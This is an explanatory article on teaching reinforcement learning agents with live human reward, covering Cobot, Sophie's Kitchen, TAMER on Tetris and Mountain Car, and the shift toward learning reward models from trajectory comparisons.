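# Teaching agents with live reward and punishment, and why the field turned to comparisons

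## Rewarding an agent while it acts, and the alternative of comparing its behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that makes a series of decisions, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A programmer usually writes the rule that assigns these rewards, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, though almost anyone could watch the agent and tell whether it was doing well. Starting around 2001, researchers built agents that learned from people pressing "good" or "bad" while the agents acted. Later researchers mostly asked people instead to look at two recorded stretches of behavior and pick the better one.

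The *trainer* is the person who watches the agent and gives it *evaluative feedback*, a signal of how good or bad its behavior is that doesn't show or name the right action. A *human reward* is evaluative feedback that the agent receives as a number, such as +1 or -1, while it acts.

Reward and punishment give the agent less information than advice or a demonstration would. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), the paper that presents their TAMER system, Knox and Stone gave reasons for using them anyway. A trainer often knows that the agent has done badly but not why, and so has no advice to give. Demonstration requires someone who can do the task, which is difficult if the task is flying a simulated helicopter or moving a robot with more joints than a simple interface can control. Judging the result is easier. In Knox and Stone's version of the problem, the agent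 sees its situation, chooses actions and occasionally receives a positive or negative number from the trainer. They leave out the programmed reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behavior.

### The vocabulary, on a floor of six squares

In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom left corner, and a charging station stands in the top right. The square the robot occupies is its *state*. At each step it takes an *action*, moving up, down, left or right. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. For now, a programmer supplies the *reward*, which is 10 points for the move that reaches the station and nothing for any other move.

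The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counted less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, gamma, a number from 0 to 1. The shortest route from the start takes three moves, so with gamma at 0.9 its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With gamma at 0 the agent is *myopic*, meaning only the immediate reward counts, so every move from the starting corner has a value of 0.

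The *state value*, V, is the return the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy. For a robot that always takes a shortest route, the values are these:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 9 | 10 | charging station |
| **Bottom row** | 8.1 (start) | 9 | 10 |

The *action value*, Q, is the expected return for taking an action now and following the policy afterwards. From the bottom middle square, a step right leads to a square worth 10, so its Q is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A step left leads back to the start, and its Q is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, which measures how much better the action is than what the agent does on average under its current policy. V on this square is 9, so stepping right has an advantage of 0 and stepping left has an advantage of -1.71.

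The correct move has an advantage of zero because this robot always makes a move that good. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between right and left whenever it stands on the bottom middle square. It travels from the start along the top row, so the other values stay the same. V on the bottom middle square drops to 8.145, halfway between 9 and 7.29, and the same step right has an advantage of +0.855. The step leads to the same place and has the same Q as before, so its advantage rose only because the robot's behavior changed.

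When a live trainer replaces the programmed reward, the robot no longer receives the 10 points. The trainer watches it move and sends it a number, which is the only reward it gets.

### Two ways of asking

A live score attaches a signed number to a recent action. The trainer presses "good" (+1) when the robot steps toward the station and "bad" (-1) when it bumps into a wall. Because people take time to react, a fast agent may have moved on to another action before the press arrives. Working out which action the press refers to is the problem of *credit assignment*.

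A *trajectory comparison* is a judgment of which of two recorded stretches of behavior is better. Reaction time no longer matters, because the person answers after watching both clips. But the answer does not show which steps within a clip were good, so that has to be inferred from many comparisons. The method also needs a stock of recorded behavior and someone to judge it, which, as Ji and Chen (2025) point out in *Pref-GUIDE*, makes it a poor fit for an agent that must adapt in real time. The two approaches have remained separate lines of work, and Bahrpeyma (2026) lists them as different families of method in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

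An agent cannot maximize "A is better than B", so researchers turn comparisons into numbers by training a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a piece of behavior. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired choices. If the reward model gives clip A a total of rA and clip B a total of rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

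P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) calculate a clip's total by adding the predicted rewards for its steps. For example, two clips from the six-square floor might have three steps each. In clip A, the robot moves closer to the station three times. In clip B, it moves closer twice and bumps into a wall once. If the reward model gives 1 for a step closer and 0 for a bump, the totals are 3 and 2, and the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Any two totals that differ by 1 give the same answer. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

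Training uses the formula to infer rewards from the person's choices. When the person picks a clip, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it had given to that choice. Here the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. An algorithm adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the total penalty over all the recorded choices.

Only differences enter the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Add a constant c to the reward for every step. A clip of k steps gains kc, so for two clips of the same length the formula becomes

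exp(rA + kc) / (exp(rA + kc) + exp(rB + kc)).

The factor exp(kc) appears in every term and cancels. If c is -2, for example, the totals fall from 3 and 2 to -3 and -4, but the probability is still 0.73. So no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine whether a step closer to the station is worth +1 or -1. The probability can change if the lengths differ. If the bump is cut from clip B, leaving two steps that still total 2, the same shift of -2 per step brings the totals to -3 for A and -2 for B, and the predicted probability of preferring A falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

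Live scores, by contrast, all change by c under such a shift. If c is -2, the trainer's +1 for each good step becomes -1, which turns praise into punishment. The shift can also change what the agent should do. If each step brings +1, a robot that maximizes its return with gamma at 0.9 does better to keep wandering than to reach the station and stop, but if each step brings -1, it should get to the station quickly.

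Someone has to choose the zero point of the reward scale. When rewards are learned from comparisons, the engineer chooses it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to average zero because the comparisons didn't determine a zero point. A trainer who gives live scores sets it with each button press, probably without realizing it.

### Clicker training and Cobot

Teaching by well-timed rewards comes from animal training. In what B. F. Skinner called *shaping*, the trainer reinforces closer and closer approximations to the wanted behavior. Roboticists had borrowed the method by 1997, when *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* described a mobile robot that learned several distinct tasks this way, all built from the same innate action sequences.

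Clicker training is a form of shaping popular with dog trainers. The trainer first pairs a click with a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the dog gets excited at the click itself. The trainer can then use clicks to guide the dog. To teach it to spin, the trainer clicks at the slightest turn of the head, later only at a turn of the body, and gives the treat when the dog completes the circle. The trainer adds the command word last. In *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) applied the technique to a software character, and the better-known robotic and simulated dogs followed in 2002. The simulated dog, which Blumberg and colleagues presented in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, learned to recognize sounds as cues and to combine its existing movements into new actions.

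The robotic dog was AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. *Training of autonomous robots*, a patent application from 2002, describes the training procedure. The inventors had first tried waiting for the robot to do the right thing by chance and then naming it, but the robot had so many behaviors that this took too long. In the clicker version, the word "good" replaced the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaced the treat. On "good", the robot tried behaviors close to the one it had just performed, according to a map of which behaviors resemble or lead to which. On "Bravo" or a pat, it stored the behavior together with the command word that followed. "Good" therefore guided a search, and the robot had no sum of rewards to maximize. As Knox and Stone later noted, neither dog project measured performance against an explicit standard, so it is hard to say how well the training worked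 or how useful it would be for teaching anything beyond tricks.

Cobot, from the same period, did treat feedback as reward in the full technical sense, and received it from hundreds of people. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot as a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users meet in virtual rooms, chat, and act by typing verbs. Cobot had answered questions there about who talked to whom since September 1999, and on May 10, 2000 it also began to act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions: staying silent, four ways of opening a topic, two ways of starting a "roll call" (a local word game in which users chime in to agree with a slogan), commenting on the state of the room, and introducing two users to each other.

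Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to give Cobot feedback. Verbs that people already used on each other, such as "hug" and "spank", also counted, but with less weight. Feedback that arrived before the next action was credited to the current one, and the learning algorithm then passed credit back to earlier states and actions. Some feedback was certainly credited to the wrong action, because Cobot still answered when spoken to and users sometimes meant to reward or punish those answers instead.

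Isbell and colleagues gave each user a separate learner and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room. They correctly expected a few people to do much of the training, and they did not want those people to control how Cobot behaved for everyone. Separate learners also kept each learning problem small, which mattered because users would soon stop training Cobot if they saw no effect.

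By October 10 Cobot had taken 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty drew any response. Of these users, 218 had given feedback 20 times or fewer. For most people the learned policy stayed close to uniform, with each action at a probability of about 0.11, as expected with so little data. The main exception was "User M", who gave 594 of the rewards and punishments and loved roll calls. The policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and Cobot's behavior shifted markedly toward them whenever M was present. "User S", who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the state of the room, and the policy for S gave those a probability of 0.38. A few policies depended on circumstances. For example, "User O" disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

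Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback, ignoring its sign, also fell, so users had not simply switched from praise to punishment. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that novelty wears off quickly in LambdaMOO, where a feature that delights people in its first week can irritate them later. The other is that users see no need to keep giving feedback once they have what they want. To support the second, they point to M and S, who both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned their tastes. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two people, and boredom could also have made them give less feedback. Either explanation is enough to support their conclusion that average reward is a bad measure of success here. The drop in feedback is also a problem for the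 method itself, because a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, which is lower than the reward the same action received when users still praised it.

When the robot in the earlier example steps right from the bottom middle square and the trainer presses "good", the press could mean several things. It could be a reward to add to the return, like the programmer's 10 points, which is how Cobot's algorithm treated feedback. Knox and Stone hold that it is a direct label on what the agent has just done, and that the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards because the trainer has already considered where the step leads. The press could also be evidence that "right" is the correct action on that square, whatever number comes with it. Or it could mean that the step was better than what the robot usually does, in which case the trainer will stop pressing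 once stepping right becomes routine. These interpretations call for different algorithms, and the systems that came after Cobot are best understood by which one they adopt.

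## Sophie's Kitchen: how untrained people use a reward signal

Isbell and colleagues built Cobot on the assumption that people would use "reward" and "punish" to score what the agent had just done, as a reinforcement learning algorithm expects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab tested that assumption by recording how 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. To their knowledge, nobody had reported such a study before. The participants came from the campus and had no training for the task, but they rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

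### The game

The robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz (2006) writes out one correct sequence of 28 actions in the doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning*. The game has about 10,000 states, and each allows two to seven actions.

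Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of the action value Q for each action in each state. After every action it updates one estimate:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best Q in the next state − old Q).

The 0.3 is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and 0.75 is the discount factor. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, Sophie picks up the flour, and the trainer sends +1. The estimate for picking up the flour rises to 0.3. Value then spreads backward to earlier actions, one step at a time. If Sophie later turns from the table to the shelf and arrives in the state where she picked up the flour, the estimate for turning rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, without any new reward.

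The trainer set each reward by dragging the mouse, up for a green bar or down for a red one. Releasing the button sent a number between -1 and +1. Sophie kept acting in the meantime. The game also gave a reward of -1 for a "disaster", such as putting the eggs in the oven, and then restarted the attempt. It applied a penalty of 0.04 in every state short of the goal.

A trainer who clicked on an object sent an *object-specific reward*. The researchers described this to participants as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", but the algorithm treated it like any other reward. The researchers had added the option only to find out what people would try to communicate with it.

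Participants could not control Sophie or tell it what to do. They trained it for as long as they liked, and then an experimenter tested whether it could bake the cake alone. They received between $5 and $10, depending on the result. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who finished the whole task.

### Rewards for an action that had not happened yet

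If people had used object-specific rewards as feedback, each reward would have concerned the object Sophie had used last. For 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of the rewards did. The researchers suspected that the other rewards were about future actions, and they found a way to test this. The bowl and the tray start out empty on the shelf, and no sensible sequence of actions puts them back there empty. A positive reward on either one while it is still there and empty must therefore mean "take this next" rather than praise for something Sophie has done.

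Fifteen of the 18 people gave rewards of this kind. Well over half gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards while the object sat empty on the shelf. In interviews, many said they had used object-specific rewards to point to the next object, or had tried to and found that it "didn't seem to work".

Rewarding an object to suggest the next action could not have worked, because Q-learning credits every reward to the previous action. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the trainer rewards the empty bowl to suggest picking it up. Picking up the bowl would be a good next step, but the algorithm raises its estimate of the value of putting the eggs back, so the robot learns something useless.

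The figure of 15 includes anyone who did this even once, and it covers only the object-specific rewards. The researchers' description of those rewards may also have encouraged people to point at things. It is unknown how many of the ordinary rewards were also meant to guide future actions. Still, other evidence suggests that people don't like to teach by scoring alone. *Power to the People*, a 2014 review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues of how people interact with learning systems, describes a 2011 experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which users could teach a simulated drone by demonstrating a task, giving an example of a concept or giving feedback. None of them taught by feedback alone, and they generally used it after the other methods.

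### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of their training session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that Sophie was earning more praise as she improved.

They offered two explanations. The first is that people treated Sophie as a social partner in need of encouragement. Some may have felt bad about punishing it, and some said in interviews that they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. The second is that people gave up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A negative reward changes an estimate inside the program, but the trainer can't see the effect until the robot returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

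The study can't separate these explanations, because everyone trained the same robot through the same interface. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change how the robot reacts to punishment, or give people another way to encourage it.

Two features of the study could also have raised the percentage. According to the written instructions, which Thomaz reproduces, the game automatically sent Sophie a negative message at every disaster and a positive one for a finished cake, so trainers didn't have to punish the worst mistakes themselves. The habit of rewarding the next object also adds to the count of positive rewards, even though a reward that means "take the bowl" isn't praise. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of the rewards, and people who punished rarely may have given large punishments.

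Later studies found the same bias toward positive feedback with other agents, so it can't just be a quirk of this game. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone confirmed it in 2012 and showed how it can lead an agent that maximizes long-term reward to avoid the goal. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) recounts that in one of Knox and Stone's tests, 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing Tetris terribly. These findings concern people who score an agent's behavior. When *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviewed the evidence, nobody had yet tested for a similar bias among people who advise an agent on which action to take.

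### Trainers who learned how the robot learns

Participants gave feedback at a rising rate through the first three quarters of a session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall off, as it had with Cobot. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward per action or more.

The researchers attribute the rise to a change in how people understood the robot. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond to it immediately. Many described the robot as a "stage" learner that improved in large jumps. This is a fair description of Q-learning, in which value spreads backward without being visible and the results appear when the robot starts a new attempt. However, the algorithm benefits more from rewards early in training, when these trainers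 gave fewer.

By contrast, many people tried object-specific rewards early on and then dropped them, saying that they "did not seem to be working". They had correctly worked out, from the robot's behavior alone, that clicking on an object made no difference.

The rise in feedback conflicts with other studies. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper that introduced COACH, cites earlier work in which trainers gave less feedback as the agent learned, and mentions fatigue as one possible reason. Session length may explain part of the conflict. Training Sophie took about half an hour and people could stop whenever they wanted, whereas Cobot's users had five months to lose interest. Someone who got tired of Sophie would have ended the session, leaving little or no decline to record. The reported rise also covers only the first three quarters of each session.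 People may have given more feedback while they were still finding out what it could do, and the declines in other studies may have come after trainers already had what they wanted. Nobody tested this explanation in Sophie's Kitchen, and the evidence that a better understanding caused the rise comes from informal interviews.

### A channel for guidance and an undo response

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier report on the same 18 people, described changes to the robot and a second round of studies then under way. By May 2006 the researchers had tested modified versions of the game with about 200 more people.

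Thomaz and Breazeal's second 2006 paper, which shares the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* with their first, gave guidance its own channel. Trainers could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, meaning "pay attention to this". Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to give them time to do so. If the trainer marked an object, the robot picked at random among the available actions that involved it. Otherwise, it chose as before. Rewards still updated the estimates afterwards. A message about the next action therefore affected the choice of that action and was no longer credited to the previous one.

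Thomaz first measured the best case by personally training the robot 20 times on a simplified task, ten times with guidance and ten without. Guidance cut the number of actions needed by 39%. For ordinary players on the full task, it cut the number by 55%. The thesis doesn't give the number of players in this comparison, but its statistics suggest about 28.

The other main change was an undo response to punishment. In the original game, a negative reward's only direct effect was to lower an estimate. In the new version, a reward below -0.25 also made Sophie reverse its last action where possible. If the trainer punished it for picking up the eggs, it immediately put them down. It could also turn back or pick up something it had just put down, but it could not take flour out of a bowl. Thomaz tested this online with 97 people, who were randomly assigned to different versions of the game. The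 task was shorter, without the spoon and the bowl, so the two experiments' results are not comparable.

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance | Online game, no undo | Online game, with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
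| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

With undo, failed attempts fell by 37%. The 12% drop in total actions was not statistically significant, but players reached their first success in 21% fewer actions. Avoiding failures matters more for a physical robot than for a simulated one, because repeated failures could destroy the physical robot.

Guidance produced larger gains, but it is much closer to an instruction than to evaluative feedback, because marking the flour rules out every action that doesn't involve flour. The experiment shows that a robot learns faster when people can give it more information, and that people can supply this information without special training. It doesn't show that a reward signal alone works any better than before. The undo result is more relevant to that question, because the trainers sent the same kind of message in both versions and the robot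 with undo made more use of it. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal concluded that punishment is partly about the past and partly about what the agent should do next.

A later version of TAMER also took feedback about future actions, but still as praise and punishment. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, a humanoid robot named Nexi learned from people's reactions to both what it had done and what it was about to do, so a trainer could punish a dangerous action before the robot carried it out.

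Another experiment made Sophie's uncertainty visible. Before acting, the robot looked in turn at the objects involved in the actions it rated about equally, so it hesitated longest when it had the most options. Trainers who saw this behavior gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain, and less when it was not, than people who trained a robot without it. Trainers in the first study had already adjusted to the learner without prompting, and the robot's gaze gave them better information for doing so.

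The follow-ups could also have helped explain why people praise more than they punish. Undo gave punishment an immediate, visible effect, which should have reduced the imbalance if people had stopped punishing because Sophie seemed to ignore them. But Thomaz reports how well the robot learned, not whether people punished it more often. There is some evidence for the other explanation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article on the experiments, describes a version of the game in which players could direct a reward at Sophie itself as well as at the kitchen in general. The numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out, as one would expect if much of the surplus praise had been encouragement for the robot, which the original game could only record as approval of its last action.

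## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's reward

Cobot and Sophie both used standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which add the trainer's reward to the return like any other reward. Knox and Stone (2008) dropped the return in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Their agent learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

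### Feedback as a finished judgment

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) explains the idea with a game of checkers. A program that learns from the result of the game gets a reward of 0 until the end, and then has to work out which of its moves won or lost the game. A person watching can punish a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because they know where it will lead. The punishment already reflects the move's later consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards.

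If this is right, each press is a label on an action, and the agent only has to predict what label a new action would get. This is supervised learning, which means learning from labeled examples. It avoids the hardest part of reinforcement learning, tracing a reward back through a long history of actions. On the six-square floor, all the moves from the starting corner had the same value for a myopic robot, because the 10 points were three moves away. A trainer who presses "good" when the robot steps right immediately gives it the missing information.

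A myopic agent takes more work to train because it has to learn which action is right wherever it goes, while an agent that looks ahead could in principle learn from a single reward at the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) concede in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. By then, Knox and Stone had begun testing less myopic agents.

In 2009 Knox and colleagues presented it as an untested conjecture that people weigh an action's distant effects before they press a button, and cited TAMER's success at Tetris as support. That success shows that the labels were good enough to learn from, but it is weaker evidence for the conjecture, because a Tetris player can judge most moves by looking at the board.

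### The learning loop

TAMER's model, H(s, a), gives the predicted human reward for taking action a in state s. Knox and Stone describe a loop that runs once per time step:

1. Read h, the trainer's feedback since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, subtract the predicted reward from h to get the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.
3. Observe the current state and take the action with the highest H.

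If the model simply stores a number for each action in each state, the adjustment is

new H = old H + step size × (h − old H).

This is Sophie's formula with the discount factor set to 0, which removes the term for the next state. In a supplement to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to turn an ordinary reinforcement learning program into TAMER, mostly by setting things to zero or removing them.

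Suppose the robot stands on the bottom middle square of the floor, with all four predictions at 0 and a step size of 0.5. It breaks the tie at random and steps left. The trainer presses "bad", so the error is -1 and H for stepping left falls to -0.5. The next time the robot is on this square, it picks among the other three actions, tries to move down and bumps into the wall. The trainer presses "bad" again, and H for moving down also falls to -0.5. On the third visit the robot steps right and the trainer presses "good". H for stepping right rises to 0.5, so from then on the robot steps right whenever it is on this square.

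The robot tried three different actions although it always took the one with the highest predicted reward. Reinforcement learning programs usually need some random actions to discover better options, but here the trainer's punishments lead the agent to try something else. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their experiments, but they note that it can fail when the trainer doesn't know that an action exists or how good it is. An agent praised for a mediocre action will keep repeating it until someone punishes the agent.

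The loop skips steps without feedback because silence is ambiguous. The trainer might be distracted, or might have stopped because the agent is doing well. If the program treated silence as a label of 0, each unrewarded step to the right would halve the robot's prediction, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125. An agent whose trainer had left satisfied would gradually lose what it had learned. Cobot's algorithm had this problem when its users stopped giving feedback.

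Only the order of the predictions within each state matters, so they don't have to match the trainer's numbers. In the example, H for stepping right is 0.5 although the trainer gave +1, and the robot still behaves correctly because 0.5 is the highest of the four. This also helps explain why the model predicts rewards for actions instead of states. When Knox and colleagues tried a model of states alone, the agent learned almost nothing. To teach such an agent, a trainer would have to give feedback that ranks all the states correctly, whereas a model of actions only needs to rank the best action highest in each state.

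### Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall onto a board, and a row disappears when blocks fill it. The game ends when the stack reaches the top. Knox and Stone's agent chose where each piece would land, and a separate routine moved it there. While the next piece was falling, the trainer could press one key to reward the last placement or another to punish it, and could press the key several times for emphasis.

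The Tetris board has more than 2^200 possible states, so the agent can't store a number for each. Instead it uses 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column, the differences between neighboring columns, and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). To predict the reward for a placement, the agent calculates how much the placement would change each feature, multiplies each change by a weight that it adjusts as it learns, and adds up the results.

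Suppose all the weights are 0, the agent makes a placement that creates two holes, and the trainer presses "bad". With a step size of 0.01, the weight for holes changes by 0.01 × (-1) × 2 = -0.02. The agent now predicts 0.02 less reward for each hole a placement would create, anywhere on the board. One press therefore changes predictions for many positions the trainer has never seen. This generalization depends on well-chosen features. A later version, Deep TAMER, used a deep neural network so that it could learn from images.

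Nine people trained agents, five of them with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. The researchers told them nothing about the features or the learning algorithm, but did suggest how to train. If the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, they could punish more and praise less until the right behavior appeared, and then reward it heavily. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

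| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are forms of policy search, which tries many policies and builds on the best ones. Both methods learned nothing in the early games but eventually played thousands of times better than the TAMER agents.

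The early lead is large enough that the small number of trainers hardly matters. It is less clear how much of the lead came from the human feedback, because different researchers designed the other programs, and not with a three-game test in mind. An early version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because it had forgotten how to play by the fifth. Knox and Stone write that TAMER does not forget in this way. They base this on agents that one of the two trained, since most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by then.

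Most of the trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the software was limiting the agent. Some of the best Tetris programs used the same kind of linear model, so the model could represent an excellent policy. But TAMER updated its weights a little after each piece, and other programs that learned this way had also done badly at Tetris. The 22 weights may also have been too few to predict a person's rewards for placements, even if they were enough to choose good ones.

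In a 2013 experiment with 46 features and up to a week of training, agents with the ordinary TAMER interface averaged 926.5 lines per game, well above the earlier 66. The changes in features and training time could both have helped, and nobody separated their effects. The best policy search result is still hundreds of times higher.

### Credit for fast actions, and Mountain Car

A Tetris trainer has more than a second to respond to each placement. Trainers have less time in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill but has too little power to drive straight up. The car rocks back and forth between two slopes to build up speed, and at each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person can press a key.

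To handle the delay, Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to one recent action, but that the agent can't know which. They divide the credit for the press among recent actions according to the probability that each was the target. They calculate these probabilities from an assumed distribution of reaction times. Psychologists' measurements of how long people take to find something in a display and press a button suggested a minimum of about 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

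This range is 0.4 seconds wide, so each second of overlap with it is worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 units of credit. If the trainer presses a key exactly at the boundary between two steps, the four latest steps receive these shares:

| Time before the press | Overlap with the range 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
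| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

If the car accelerated left during the two oldest of these steps and right during the two most recent, accelerating left gets 0.75 of the credit and accelerating right gets 0.25. A simplified model might have one weight for each direction, both starting at 0, and a step size of 0.1. A press of +1 then adds 0.075 to the left weight and 0.025 to the right weight. The left weight gains three times as much, although the car was accelerating right when the press arrived. The real model also used the car's position and speed.

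The assumption that a press refers to a single action will sometimes be wrong. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm because the credit is spread over several steps. A trainer who consistently takes longer than 0.6 seconds is a bigger problem, since the action they mean gets no credit. Knox and colleagues suggested measuring each trainer's reaction times and adjusting the distribution to fit, though the Mountain Car agents used the same range for everyone. The method also can't handle rewards for future actions, which most of Sophie's trainers gave. The instructions for Mountain Car therefore warned people not to reward or punish actions they only expected.

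Nineteen people took part, four of whom had no computer science background. Each trained three agents for up to 20 trips to the goal. The researchers treated the first agent as practice and reported the results for the other two. They compared TAMER with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm similar to Q-learning, which learned from a programmed reward of -1 per step. They tuned one version of Sarsa to perform best over 3 trips and another to perform best over 20.

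On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-trip version of Sarsa throughout. They beat the 20-trip version for the first five trips and then did about as well. Over all 20 trips, they took fewer steps in total than either version. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-trip version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

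This comparison is fairer than the one for Tetris, because Sarsa used the same features and ran on the same task. It favored Sarsa in one respect, since the researchers tested at least fifty settings for each version and did not count those runs as learning time. But the TAMER trainers, or at least those with a background in artificial intelligence, had practiced driving the car themselves until they knew a good strategy.

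Knox and Stone concluded that human training produces a good policy after very few attempts, while well-tuned autonomous learning reaches a higher peak after many more. The Tetris results support both claims, but the Mountain Car results mainly support the first, because the 20-trip version of Sarsa caught up with TAMER without clearly overtaking it. Knox and Stone proposed using human reward early and the programmed reward later, and they later tested several ways of combining the two.

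### How much feedback people give, and what raises it

The nine Tetris trainers gave most of their feedback in the first few games. Knox had worried about this in advance and warned the Mountain Car trainers that one of the biggest dangers to the results was settling for an agent that was "good enough". In two later studies, researchers tried to get trainers to give more feedback and tested whether it improved the agents.

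For *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues recruited undergraduates to train TAMER agents to play Tetris. In one experiment, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their agents played about equally well. A statistical test put the odds at more than four to one in favor of no difference on each measure. The researchers had suspected that the students who knew they were teaching would stop once the agent was doing reasonably well, and that the critics would carry on and so produce better agents.

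In another experiment, the agent deliberately played worse when its trainer gave feedback less often. The researchers compared it with an ordinary agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward. In a third group, the agent played badly at times copied from another trainer's session, so its mistakes were unrelated to the feedback it was getting. This control helped the researchers tell whether trainers were responding to bad play in general or to bad play that followed a lapse in their attention.

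Across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers then looked only at people who had trained a reasonably good agent, reasoning that deliberate mistakes are noticeable only if the agent otherwise plays well. Among these, the reactive agents received the most feedback, but the comparison with the ordinary agents involved 10 people against 16 and fell just short of statistical significance. Knox and colleagues present bad behavior as a way for agents to get more attention, but the evidence is thin because it depends on a subgroup defined by how well the training went.

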